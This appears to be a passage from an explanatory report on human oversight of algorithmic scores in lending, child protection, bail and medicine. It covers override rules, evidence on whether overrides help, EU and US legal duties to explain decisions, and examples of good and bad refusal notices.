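All of these arrangements take time, and people respond to them differently. In the 2026 experiment, people who felt they knew enough about universities reported more trust in the AI when they had to decide first, while those who felt they knew little reported more trust when they saw its answer immediately. But how much people thought they knew made no clear difference to how often they followed the AI. An arrangement can therefore please some officers and irritate others without improving their decisions.

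A lender can limit the cost by checking only some files closely. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first decision only when the AI's confidence is low. The invented lender could also start with refusals. At ten minutes each, its 240 refusals, which contain 100 mistakes, take 40 hours to check, and its 760 approvals, which contain 60 mistakes, take about 127 hours. If checks catch half of the mistakes in each group, an hour spent on refusals is worth €625 to the lender and an hour on approvals €474, even though a lost customer costs it only a quarter as much as a default. Checking refusals first also helps applicants who were wrongly refused because of their score.

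### The American rule on independent review

US law treats some medical software differently depending on whether a doctor can check its advice. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law excludes software from this category if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

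The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on these criteria. The agency issued it on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the last criterion in other ways, but it recommends that the software or its labelling give the professional:

- the purpose of the software, and the users and patients it is for
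- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing, so that she can judge whether it suits her patients
- the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data

In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure. It shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline and flags any expected information missing from the medical record. This is close to what Fok and Weld's argument requires, because the doctor can compare the patient with the guideline herself. The FDA also advises developers to put the most important information first to avoid overloading doctors.

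Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA adds that people rely more on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, unless the program predicts such an event within 24 hours. Many cases lie in between, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the agency still hasn't settled when a decision counts as time-critical.

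The criterion requires only that a professional be able to review the advice. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but its list of recommendations doesn't include evidence that doctors notice wrong advice. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased AI misled clinicians even when they saw explanations that should have exposed the bias. A program could therefore display everything on the FDA's list and leave doctors about as likely to follow its mistakes as they would be without that information.

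### When checking has become a formality

A manager can start with the workload. If a proper check takes ten minutes and an officer has to decide 80 files in an eight-hour day, she has six minutes per file and can't properly check them all, whatever the lender's policy requires.

The time an officer spends on a single file is harder to interpret. In Spillner and colleagues' 2025 analysis, people who made their final decision in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, while those who took more than 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time, presumably because they spent longer on harder cases. A quick decision on an easy file is therefore not a sign of carelessness. It is more worrying if an officer spends the same few seconds on every file, including those with contradictory documents.

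The manager can also see whether officers open the documents behind the score. An officer who never opens a bank record can't be checking it, though opening it doesn't prove that she read it. The manager would learn more from a short conversation with her about a few recent files. If she checked them, she should be able to name something she compared with the score, such as the date on a bank letter. If she can only repeat the reasons on the screen, she probably read nothing else.

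The most direct method is to move the planted errors from the comprehension test into officers' ordinary work, using copies of old applications so that no real applicant is affected. If officers who check properly catch half of these errors, such an officer would miss ten in a row only about once in 1,000 times, so a manager who sees that happen can be fairly sure that the officer isn't checking properly. The test covers only the kinds of error the lender plants. The lender should also tell officers that such files exist, which is fairer to them and gives them a reason to look, because they know a check is more likely to find something.

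## Letting the decision-maker override the score

A loan officer who finds a mistake in a file can help the applicant only if the lender lets her override the score. Institutions often present this freedom as a safeguard against the score's errors. In practice, overrides have improved decisions in some places and made them worse in others, and an institution can't tell whether its overrides are helping just by counting them.

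### Who may override, and in which direction

An officer can override the score by approving an applicant whose score would mean refusal (a lenient override) or refusing one whose score would mean approval (a harsh override). The invented lender could let any officer make both kinds of override, reserve them for senior staff, or require a supervisor's approval for only one kind.

Workers at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate a family if the score for the risk of a child's removal from home is 18 or more. She needs no approval to investigate a family with a low score, so the policy makes it harder to overlook a child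 in danger than to investigate a family unnecessarily.

A rule can also implicitly push overrides in one direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the eastern United States where a score helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The officials who prepare the report for the judge can recommend an override in specific situations if a supervisor approves. They do so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Perhaps they expect blame if a defendant they wanted released commits a crime, but not if they recommend detention, because nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved well.

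The lender could also let any officer override the score to correct a fact, but require a supervisor's approval when the override rests on the officer's own judgement. Anyone can later check a bank's letter apologising for wrongly recording a missed payment, but nobody else can check an officer's impression that an applicant is trustworthy.

### Having to explain only disagreement

Many institutions want a reason for each override. If they ask for none when the decision-maker agrees, agreeing becomes the easier choice.

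A British immigration tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) has drawn this criticism. It applies rules to migrants' records and recommends what action a Home Office caseworker should consider next. *Automating the hostile environment* recounts how the campaign group Privacy International spent a year on freedom-of-information requests before it received documents about the tool, including manuals for caseworkers and managers. Parts of the rules remain secret, and the ICO (2024), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the Home Office could withhold them to protect immigration controls.

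In November 2024, the Guardian described the training manuals in *AI tool could influence Home Office immigration decisions, critics say*. Caseworkers who rejected a recommendation for an enforced return had to tick boxes and write an explanation, while those who accepted it clicked a button and confirmed that the other systems were up to date. Privacy International feared that caseworkers would approve recommendations uncritically.

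The Home Office replied that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its individual merits, but declined to comment on whether the design favoured acceptance. It described the tool to the ICO as a way to spare staff from "searching for the next suitable action". Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025, arguing that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review. According to Computer Weekly, the complaint also covers a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring.

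The Home Office's reply doesn't answer the criticism. A caseworker may look at every case and still accept a doubtful recommendation because rejecting it takes longer. Settling the matter would require knowing how often caseworkers reject recommendations, and how often they would if accepting them took as much writing as rejecting them.

Evidence from American courts suggests that such burdens matter. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, in addition to any information it provides. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can point to it if things go wrong. Requiring an explanation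 only for disagreement adds paperwork to the risk of departing from the recommendation.

Requiring officers to give a reason whether they follow or override the score removes the imbalance but takes time. Suppose officers at the invented lender override 70 of 1,000 recommendations and need three minutes to write each reason. Writing reasons only for overrides takes 3.5 hours, while writing them for all 1,000 decisions takes 50. The lender could instead require a reason whenever the score recommends refusal or the officer refuses. With 240 recommended refusals and 30 cases where the officer refuses an applicant the score would approve, that takes 13.5 hours and gives every refused applicant a reason written by a person.

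Loan officers who have to explain why they agree with a score may soon write "I agree with the score" every time. The lender could ask them to name one fact they verified, and it needs to store the reasons so that someone can check them later.

### What 70 overrides do to accuracy and profit

Suppose those 70 overrides consist of 40 lenient ones and 30 harsh ones, and that somebody could see how all the loans would have turned out:

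| | 40 recommended refusals approved | 30 recommended approvals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 24 repay | 9 would have defaulted |
| Officer wrong | 16 default | 21 would have repaid |
| Share right | 60% | 30% |
| Share right if picked at random | 42% | 8% |
| Change in right decisions | +8 | −12 |
| Change in profit | −€20,000 | +€7,500 |

Both groups contain a larger share of the score's mistakes than random picking would have found, so the officers clearly have some ability to spot them. Yet the number of right decisions falls from 840 to 836, and accuracy from 84.0% to 83.6%. Officers need to be right in more than half of their overrides to raise accuracy, which is hard when they override approvals because so few approvals are mistakes.

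To maximise accuracy, the lender should keep the lenient overrides and stop the harsh ones, but to maximise profit it should do the opposite. Of the people whom officers approved against the score, 40% defaulted, which is above the lender's threshold of 20%. Of the 30 whom they refused against the score, 30% would have defaulted, so refusing them was sensible even though most would have repaid. Overall, the overrides reduce profit from €230,000 to €217,500.

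Whether overrides save money depends on how much more a default costs than a lost good customer. At the invented lender, a default costs four times as much. If it cost five times as much, and a lost good customer counted as 1, the score's 60 defaults and 100 lost customers would cost 60 × 5 + 100 = 400. The overrides would raise the total to 432, from 67 defaults and 97 lost customers, because the lenient ones add 56 and the harsh ones save only 24. Lenient overrides save money only if a default costs less than 1.5 times as much as a lost customer, and harsh ones only if it costs more than 2.3 times as much, so no lender with these officers would gain from both.

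A lender therefore has to tell officers what it counts as a good override. An officer who thinks she should approve anyone more likely than not to repay will lose the lender money, even if she is excellent at judging who will repay.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A real lender can't fill in the right-hand column of the table, because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. It sees only the 16 defaults among the lenient overrides, so a manager who judges officers by visible losses will teach them to refuse more people. Courts likewise never learn whether the defendants they detain would have returned for trial. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

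One way around it is to show the score in some cases and hide it in others, at random. Suppose the invented lender does this with two groups of 1,000 applicants:

| | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Officers without the score | 680 | 120 |
| Officers with the score | 703 | 67 |

The lender still doesn't know how many refused applicants would have repaid. But because it formed the groups at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would repay. If officers with the score approved 23 more of them, they must have wrongly refused 23 fewer. They also made 53 fewer loans that ended in default, so they made 76 fewer mistakes in all. In symbols:

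change in mistakes = change in defaults − change in repaid loans = −53 − 23 = −76

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) derives this result for bail decisions. The result requires that showing the score affects outcomes only through the decision. In lending, the comparison would fail if officers told applicants about their scores and some tried harder to repay as a result. The method also gives only a range for how well the score would do without any human.

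Angelova and colleagues had no such experiment, but in the city they studied, chance largely determined which judge got each defendant. To see how their method works, suppose a lender assigns applications to loan officers at random. Among applicants below a certain score, officers who approve 70% see 6% of their loans default, those who approve 80% see 7%, and those who approve 90% see 8%. Extending this trend to 100% gives an estimated default rate of 9% if the lender approved everyone in that range. The estimate is good only if the trend continues, but it includes people whom some officers refused.

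The lender could also approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the score favoured but officers wanted to refuse. With the figures above, it would lose an average of €250 on each loan. Ten loans would cost €2,500 and provide little evidence, so the lender would have to collect results over several years. Borrowers who default may suffer too, so the lender would need to keep the loans small.

### Hotline workers with faulty scores

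A technical fault in Allegheny County gave researchers a rare chance to see what professionals do with wrong scores. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, some of the data did not reach the model correctly, so workers saw scores that differed, often slightly and sometimes greatly, from the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions in 11,802 referrals (reports to the hotline) from 2015 to 2017.

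Workers took notice of the tool but did not follow it blindly. The share of referrals they investigated stayed at around 45%, though it rose from 58% to 71% among those that deserved the highest-risk flag. They investigated 66% of the referrals that carried the flag, and 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault.

The workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. The county went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had seen real problems. When scores were too high, the workers clearly corrected for them only in the top range, and even there they investigated more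 than half of the wrongly flagged cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers did so well. They could look up the correct information in the county's records, they had heard the caller's account, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. New workers who have always had a score may be less able to work without one. The tool also didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have helped workers notice the fault or discouraged them from looking at the records.

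The county applied the same approval rule throughout, so the study can't show what would have happened under other rules. The recalculated scores also reflect some information that changed as cases developed, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the fault.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a stronger test in *Better Together?*, randomizing whether child-protection workers could see a similar score. The trial took place in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about six people discussed each referral and had to agree on whether to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for some families but not for others. Teams did not have to use the score or explain why they departed from it, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

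Grimon and Mills then looked at hospital records, which include injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family. Among 3,431 children with enough follow-up, those whose teams had the score averaged 0.15 later hospital visits for injuries, 29% fewer than the average of 0.21 for the rest. Based on the published standard error, the true reduction could be between about 6% and 51%. The researchers chose this group after registering their plan, but the main results held when they included all the children.

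Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but not more families overall or more with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The notes suggest that teams with the score talked more about the other children in the family, who had custody, and what was new in the latest report. The score summarised the family's history but did not use the new report, so perhaps it freed the teams to concentrate on the new report.

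Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the families with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this did no better than the teams with the score, although the difference was not statistically significant. Making investigation compulsory for every child with a score of 20 would have raised the share of referrals investigated from 30% to 36%, for a modest further benefit. This is evidence against a stricter version of Allegheny's rule, at least where workers already use the score well.

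Some critics fear that combining scores with overrides will lead to worse treatment of minorities. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, and the gap largely closed when teams had the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Grimon and Mills cite an earlier version of Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's (2026) *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* as evidence that the Allegheny tool also reduced racial disparities. Vaithianathan helped develop these tools, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

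### Judges who override bail scores

Evidence from bail courts is much less favourable to human judgement. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges released defendants in 54% of the cases where the algorithm recommended detention and overrode 12% of its recommendations to release.

A judge may override the algorithm only because she wants to release more people than its designers did. To remove the effect of this preference, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again had the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest scores. On average, the judges' choices led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than the algorithm's.

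About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were no more experienced than their colleagues, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that somebody else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

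The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best 10% and let only them override the score, even with hundreds of cases per judge. A lender with a few dozen overrides per officer would find it harder still to identify its best officers.

Pressure from voters doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before an election and returned to their usual rate afterwards, but misconduct hardly changed.

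A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, and a recommendation derived from it. She disagreed with the recommendation 30% of the time when she didn't see it and 25% when she did, but her error rate was the same. Following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's for missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, with some signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

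When judges in Utah overrode the same score, they were usually harsher than it recommended, whereas the judge in Dane County was usually more lenient. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Utah trial with 9,855 cases, which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges imposed cash bail against the score's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases without the score and in 46.1% with it. They released people against the recommendation in only about 5%. A company that sells such a score therefore can't predict from one court whether judges elsewhere will be more lenient or harsher than it recommends.

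### Why the studies disagree

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. The Colorado trial compared people who had a score with people who didn't, while the study of 62 judges compared people who had a score with the score alone. People can make better decisions with a score than without one and still do worse than the score alone, as they did in the pooled laboratory experiments.

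The comparison with the score alone also depends on the threshold. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they measured only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the algorithm's recommendations unchanged. The algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, deciding alone, imposed it in 25%. Because most defendants stay out of trouble, the harsher of the two will tend to make more mistakes if all mistakes count equally. The algorithm's poor performance in Dane County may therefore be due partly to its threshold rather than its ranking. The trial also tested only one judge, who could be one of the better ones.

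The people in these studies also had different information. Caseworkers in Colorado and Allegheny knew what the caller had just reported, which the Colorado score left out. The 62 judges usually decided before the hearing, using a report that showed the algorithm's inputs and a few other facts. They had less information to add, and most of what they added was noise. An officer who sees only the score and its inputs is in the judges' position, while one who has spoken to the applicant and read the bank's letter is closer to the caseworkers.

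Finally, a score may not measure what the decision-maker needs to know. Imai and colleagues point out that a bail score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that behavior. A judge could accept that a defendant is high-risk and still override the score because bail would make no difference. Similarly, a caseworker might pass over a family that a visit wouldn't help. Researchers who evaluate overrides only by the predicted risk would count such decisions as mistakes.

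*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal justice, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It would be a mistake to apply this finding about judges to child protection, where the only large randomized trial described here found a considerable benefit.

### Letting people adjust the score slightly

Some people won't use an algorithm unless they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast how well school students would do on a test. They earned more for accurate forecasts and could use either their own or those of an imperfect statistical model. In one experiment, just under half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by a limited amount, and the share was similar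 whether the limit was ten percentile points or two. People who could adjust the model's forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the model.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the experiment and mostly confirmed the effect, but had some difficulty reproducing it consistently. Letting people choose the model's training method also made them more willing to use the model, but letting them choose its inputs did not.

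These were online forecasting games, and willingness to use a model is only part of what a lender needs. But limiting how far officers can adjust an estimate also limits the damage from poor judgement. Suppose the invented lender lets officers move an applicant's estimated chance of default by up to five percentage points. They can then change the outcome only for applicants between 15% and 25%, where the decision matters least. If the estimates are well calibrated, the worst mistakes, approving someone at 25% or refusing someone at 15%, each cost €125 on average.

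But the same limit would harm the applicant whose missed payment was the bank's mistake. The lender's original formula put her chance of default at 35%, and the officer could lower it only to 30%, which still means refusal. If the officer removes the false entry and runs the formula again, the estimate falls to 19.8% and she gets the loan. The lender should therefore limit adjustments based on an officer's impression, but not corrections of facts.

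### Whether human oversight protects people

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against relying on overrides. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and blame front-line staff for the results. Green wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both claims to public review.

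*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own prejudices still influenced those decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The study found that they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

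Discrimination is particularly hard for an individual overseer to detect. A loan officer can't tell from one refused woman's file that the score refuses too many women, so an auditor has to find that out. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about whether a loan officer can spot a bank's mistake in a single file.

The hotline workers in Allegheny found mistakes in individual files without being warned about the fault. Colorado's teams used the score well while departing from it freely. An institution that abolished overrides would lose these benefits, and many affected people would rather have a person decide. Even so, institutions still need the evidence Green demands. The bail studies show that skilled professionals can override confidently for years without improving anything, and an institution can only find out whether its overrides help by measuring the results.

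### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so a credit score needs different arrangements from a machine that could injure someone.

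When people are identified remotely by biometric data, such as their faces, the article generally also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It doesn't require a second opinion on credit scores, or specify whether an officer must give reasons for agreeing, disagreeing or both.

Article 14 mainly concerns what the provider builds. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article expressly requires evidence that overrides improve decisions, although a regulator could read the word "effectively" that way. If the invented lender gave officers an override button but marked them down for each use, it would struggle to show that they had the authority that Article 26 requires.

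## Explaining the decision to the person it affects

If the loan officer doesn't override a refusal, the applicant gets a letter. She hasn't seen the lender's screen and knows nothing about the score's error rates, but she knows things about her case that the lender doesn't. European and American law give her some right to know the reasons for the decision. Experiments suggest that reasons make people feel better informed, but not that they enable people to tell whether a system is fair.

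### What a refused applicant wants to know

A loan officer needs to know which scores to doubt, but a refused applicant cares about her own case. She is often the best person to check the lender's facts, because she knows, for example, whether she paid a bill. She also wants to judge whether the reasons are acceptable and to know what she can do now, such as correct a record, ask for a smaller loan or wait.

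An explanation that is enough for the officer may not be enough for the applicant. An officer who has the bank record open may need only "Missed payment: −80", but the applicant can't dispute it until she knows which payment the lender means and who reported it.

In a preliminary study for *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 58 people a fictional home loan refusal with five kinds of explanation. When asked what they would contest, 28 named the factors or their weights, and 10 named the use of AI itself. Twenty-five preferred a feature attribution combined with a counterfactual, and no other kind got more than nine votes. This combination also contained the most information, which may be why people preferred it.

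People also care whether they could have acted differently. In *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people to think aloud about automated decisions. One approved of a refusal because it came with alternatives, such as borrowing less. The paper's title quotes another participant's objection to statistics about similar people. Some thought an outcome was undeserved if it depended on something the person couldn't control.

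### A refused phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case on such explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the assessment had been made. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

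The EU's Court of Justice sets out the facts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Her score was good, so the explanation didn't fit the refusal. She couldn't tell whether the company had used wrong data, miscalculated the score or given a different assessment to the operator that refused her.

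Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, then rejected CK's request on the ground that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. CK sued again, and the court appointed an expert, who thought she needed at least:

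- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earned the same value

The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A detailed enough list could expose a false explanation. If two people had the same values but different scores, the company couldn't have applied the formula it disclosed.

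The Court of Justice took a different approach in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it isn't concise or intelligible. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes that a detailed description of every step isn't enough either. The explanation is meant to let the person give their view of the decision and contest it.

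So a company can fail by disclosing too little or by disclosing something the person can't use. "Equal weighting" was too vague for CK to find a mistake. The invented lender's first formula, with its e^(−z), would be precise, but most applicants couldn't do much with it. The words "actually applied" also matter for complex models. If a feature attribution misrepresents what the model did, a lender that copies it into a letter has arguably not described the principles it applied, even if the letter is clear.

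If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, or if the information would reveal other people's data, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would reveal a business secret.

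This prevents a company from settling the matter just by claiming a trade secret, but CK may have to rely on someone else to check the explanation. The expert had wanted her to be able to verify it herself. Arthur Cox advises companies to have a simple explanation ready, in the hope that they won't need to disclose technical details. That is sensible for a company, but an applicant can't tell from a simple explanation alone whether it is true.

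The Court of Justice's ruling also came late for a dispute over a phone contract, more than five years after an Austrian court had found in CK's favour. Because the Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, CK still had to wait for a court in Vienna to decide what the company had to disclose to her.

### When a score counts as a decision

Dun & Bradstreet could have argued that it made no decision, because the phone company turned CK away. The CJEU had already addressed that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), a case about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau that has since published its points table.

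Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains, it applies if there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's scores were clearly automated, and a refused loan is clearly significant, so the dispute was about whether a score is a decision. The Court held that it is when a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The bureau could say it had only prepared a decision, while the bank would have to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

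Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* points out that the Court also read Article 22 as a general ban, so a person doesn't have to invoke it. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

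It is less clear how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. The Court relied on a finding that a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". In the earlier example of 70 overrides, officers at the invented lender approved 40 of the 240 applicants whom the score would have refused, so a low score led to refusal in 83% of cases. Lawyers could dispute whether that is "almost all". The invented lender also calculates its own score, so a court might instead ask whether the officers or the score make the decision. If the officers follow the score without checking it, their names on the letters may do little to show that they decide.

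In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. This proposal is separate from the 2026 amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act.

### Article 86 and the American rule on reasons

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap left by Article 22 of the GDPR. It lets a person ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers nearly all the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring.

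Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so a lender can't avoid explaining a refusal by pointing out that an officer signed it. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It requires an explanation of the "main elements" of the decision, which leaves open whether the lender has to say what would have changed the outcome. It is also doubtful whether applicants can use the right before December 2027, because it depends on the classification of high-risk systems.

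American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades, whether or not they use AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a statement of reasons, and its main regulation, Regulation B, requires those reasons to be specific. The lender must either state the main reasons in its notice or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

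The same commentary lets lenders explain much less than the EU court described. They don't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. "Missed payment" and "length of account history" might therefore satisfy the American rule for the invented applicant. She would know which records to check, but not how far she was from approval or what she would have needed to get it. But an American applicant is told her reasons, or at least her right to them, without having to know the law, whereas CK had to ask for hers.

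### A bad notice and a good one

The invented applicant scored 510 against a cutoff of 550. She has one missed payment, a short account history and a fairly good income. Here is a bad notice:

> Thank you for your application. Our advanced scoring system assessed it carefully and fairly. Unfortunately, your score of 510 does not meet our requirements. The system gives appropriate weight to payment behaviour, account history and income. We cannot provide further details for reasons of confidentiality.

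This is polite and contains no false statement about the model, but it has the same fault as the explanation CK received, because the applicant can't tell which fact lowered her score. She may even think her income was too low, when it raised her score.

Here is a better one, with some more invented details:

> We have refused your application for a loan of €8,000. A computer model gave you 510 points, and we normally lend to people with at least 550. Maria Weber, a loan officer, checked your file and made the final decision. We used these facts: a missed credit card payment in March 2026 and an account opened in August 2025, both reported by your bank, and a monthly income of €2,900, taken from your payslips. The missed payment was the main reason. Without it, you would have scored 600. Your short account history also lowered your score, but with a typical history you would still have scored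 only about 525. Your income raised your score. If any of these facts is wrong, you can send us proof, and we will correct it and calculate your score again. If they are all correct, the missed payment will stop counting in March 2028, but our rules may change before then.

The notice gives the month and the source, so the applicant can now recognise the bank's mistake. She also learns that waiting for her account to age probably won't be enough. The notice leaves out the feature attribution's −80 because she might add it back to 510 and get 590 instead of 600. It reveals the cutoff and a few effects, but a competitor couldn't rebuild the model from them.

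The sentence about Maria Weber has to be true. If she spent five seconds on the file, the notice misleads the applicant about who decided. If she had refused someone whom the score would have approved, the notice would have to give her reasons rather than those behind the score.

It is also hard to decide how long the explanation should be. In Yurrita and colleagues' main experiment, 134 people saw an explanation similar to this one. When asked what else they would have liked, 51 wanted to know more about the process or the algorithm, while 23 worried that more information would make the explanation harder to understand. The lender could send the short notice to everyone and add more detail on a second page for those who want it.

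### Which parts of the process make people feel fairly treated

The style of an explanation may matter less to an applicant than its designers expect. After the interviews, Binns and colleagues ran two online experiments with invented cases in which the person got a bad outcome, such as a refused loan or an expensive insurance premium. They used four styles of explanation: feature attributions, counterfactuals, similar earlier cases, and statistics about people in the same groups, such as those of the same sex or age.

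In the first experiment, each of 325 people saw only one style, or no explanation, across 12 cases. The style made little difference to how just they considered the decisions. In the second, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and their ratings differed clearly by style. They rated explanations based on similar cases worst, particularly compared with counterfactuals. An applicant who gets one letter may therefore hardly notice its style, while someone who applies to four lenders can compare their explanations. The published tests seem to compare the styles only with each other, so they don't show whether any explanation was better than none.

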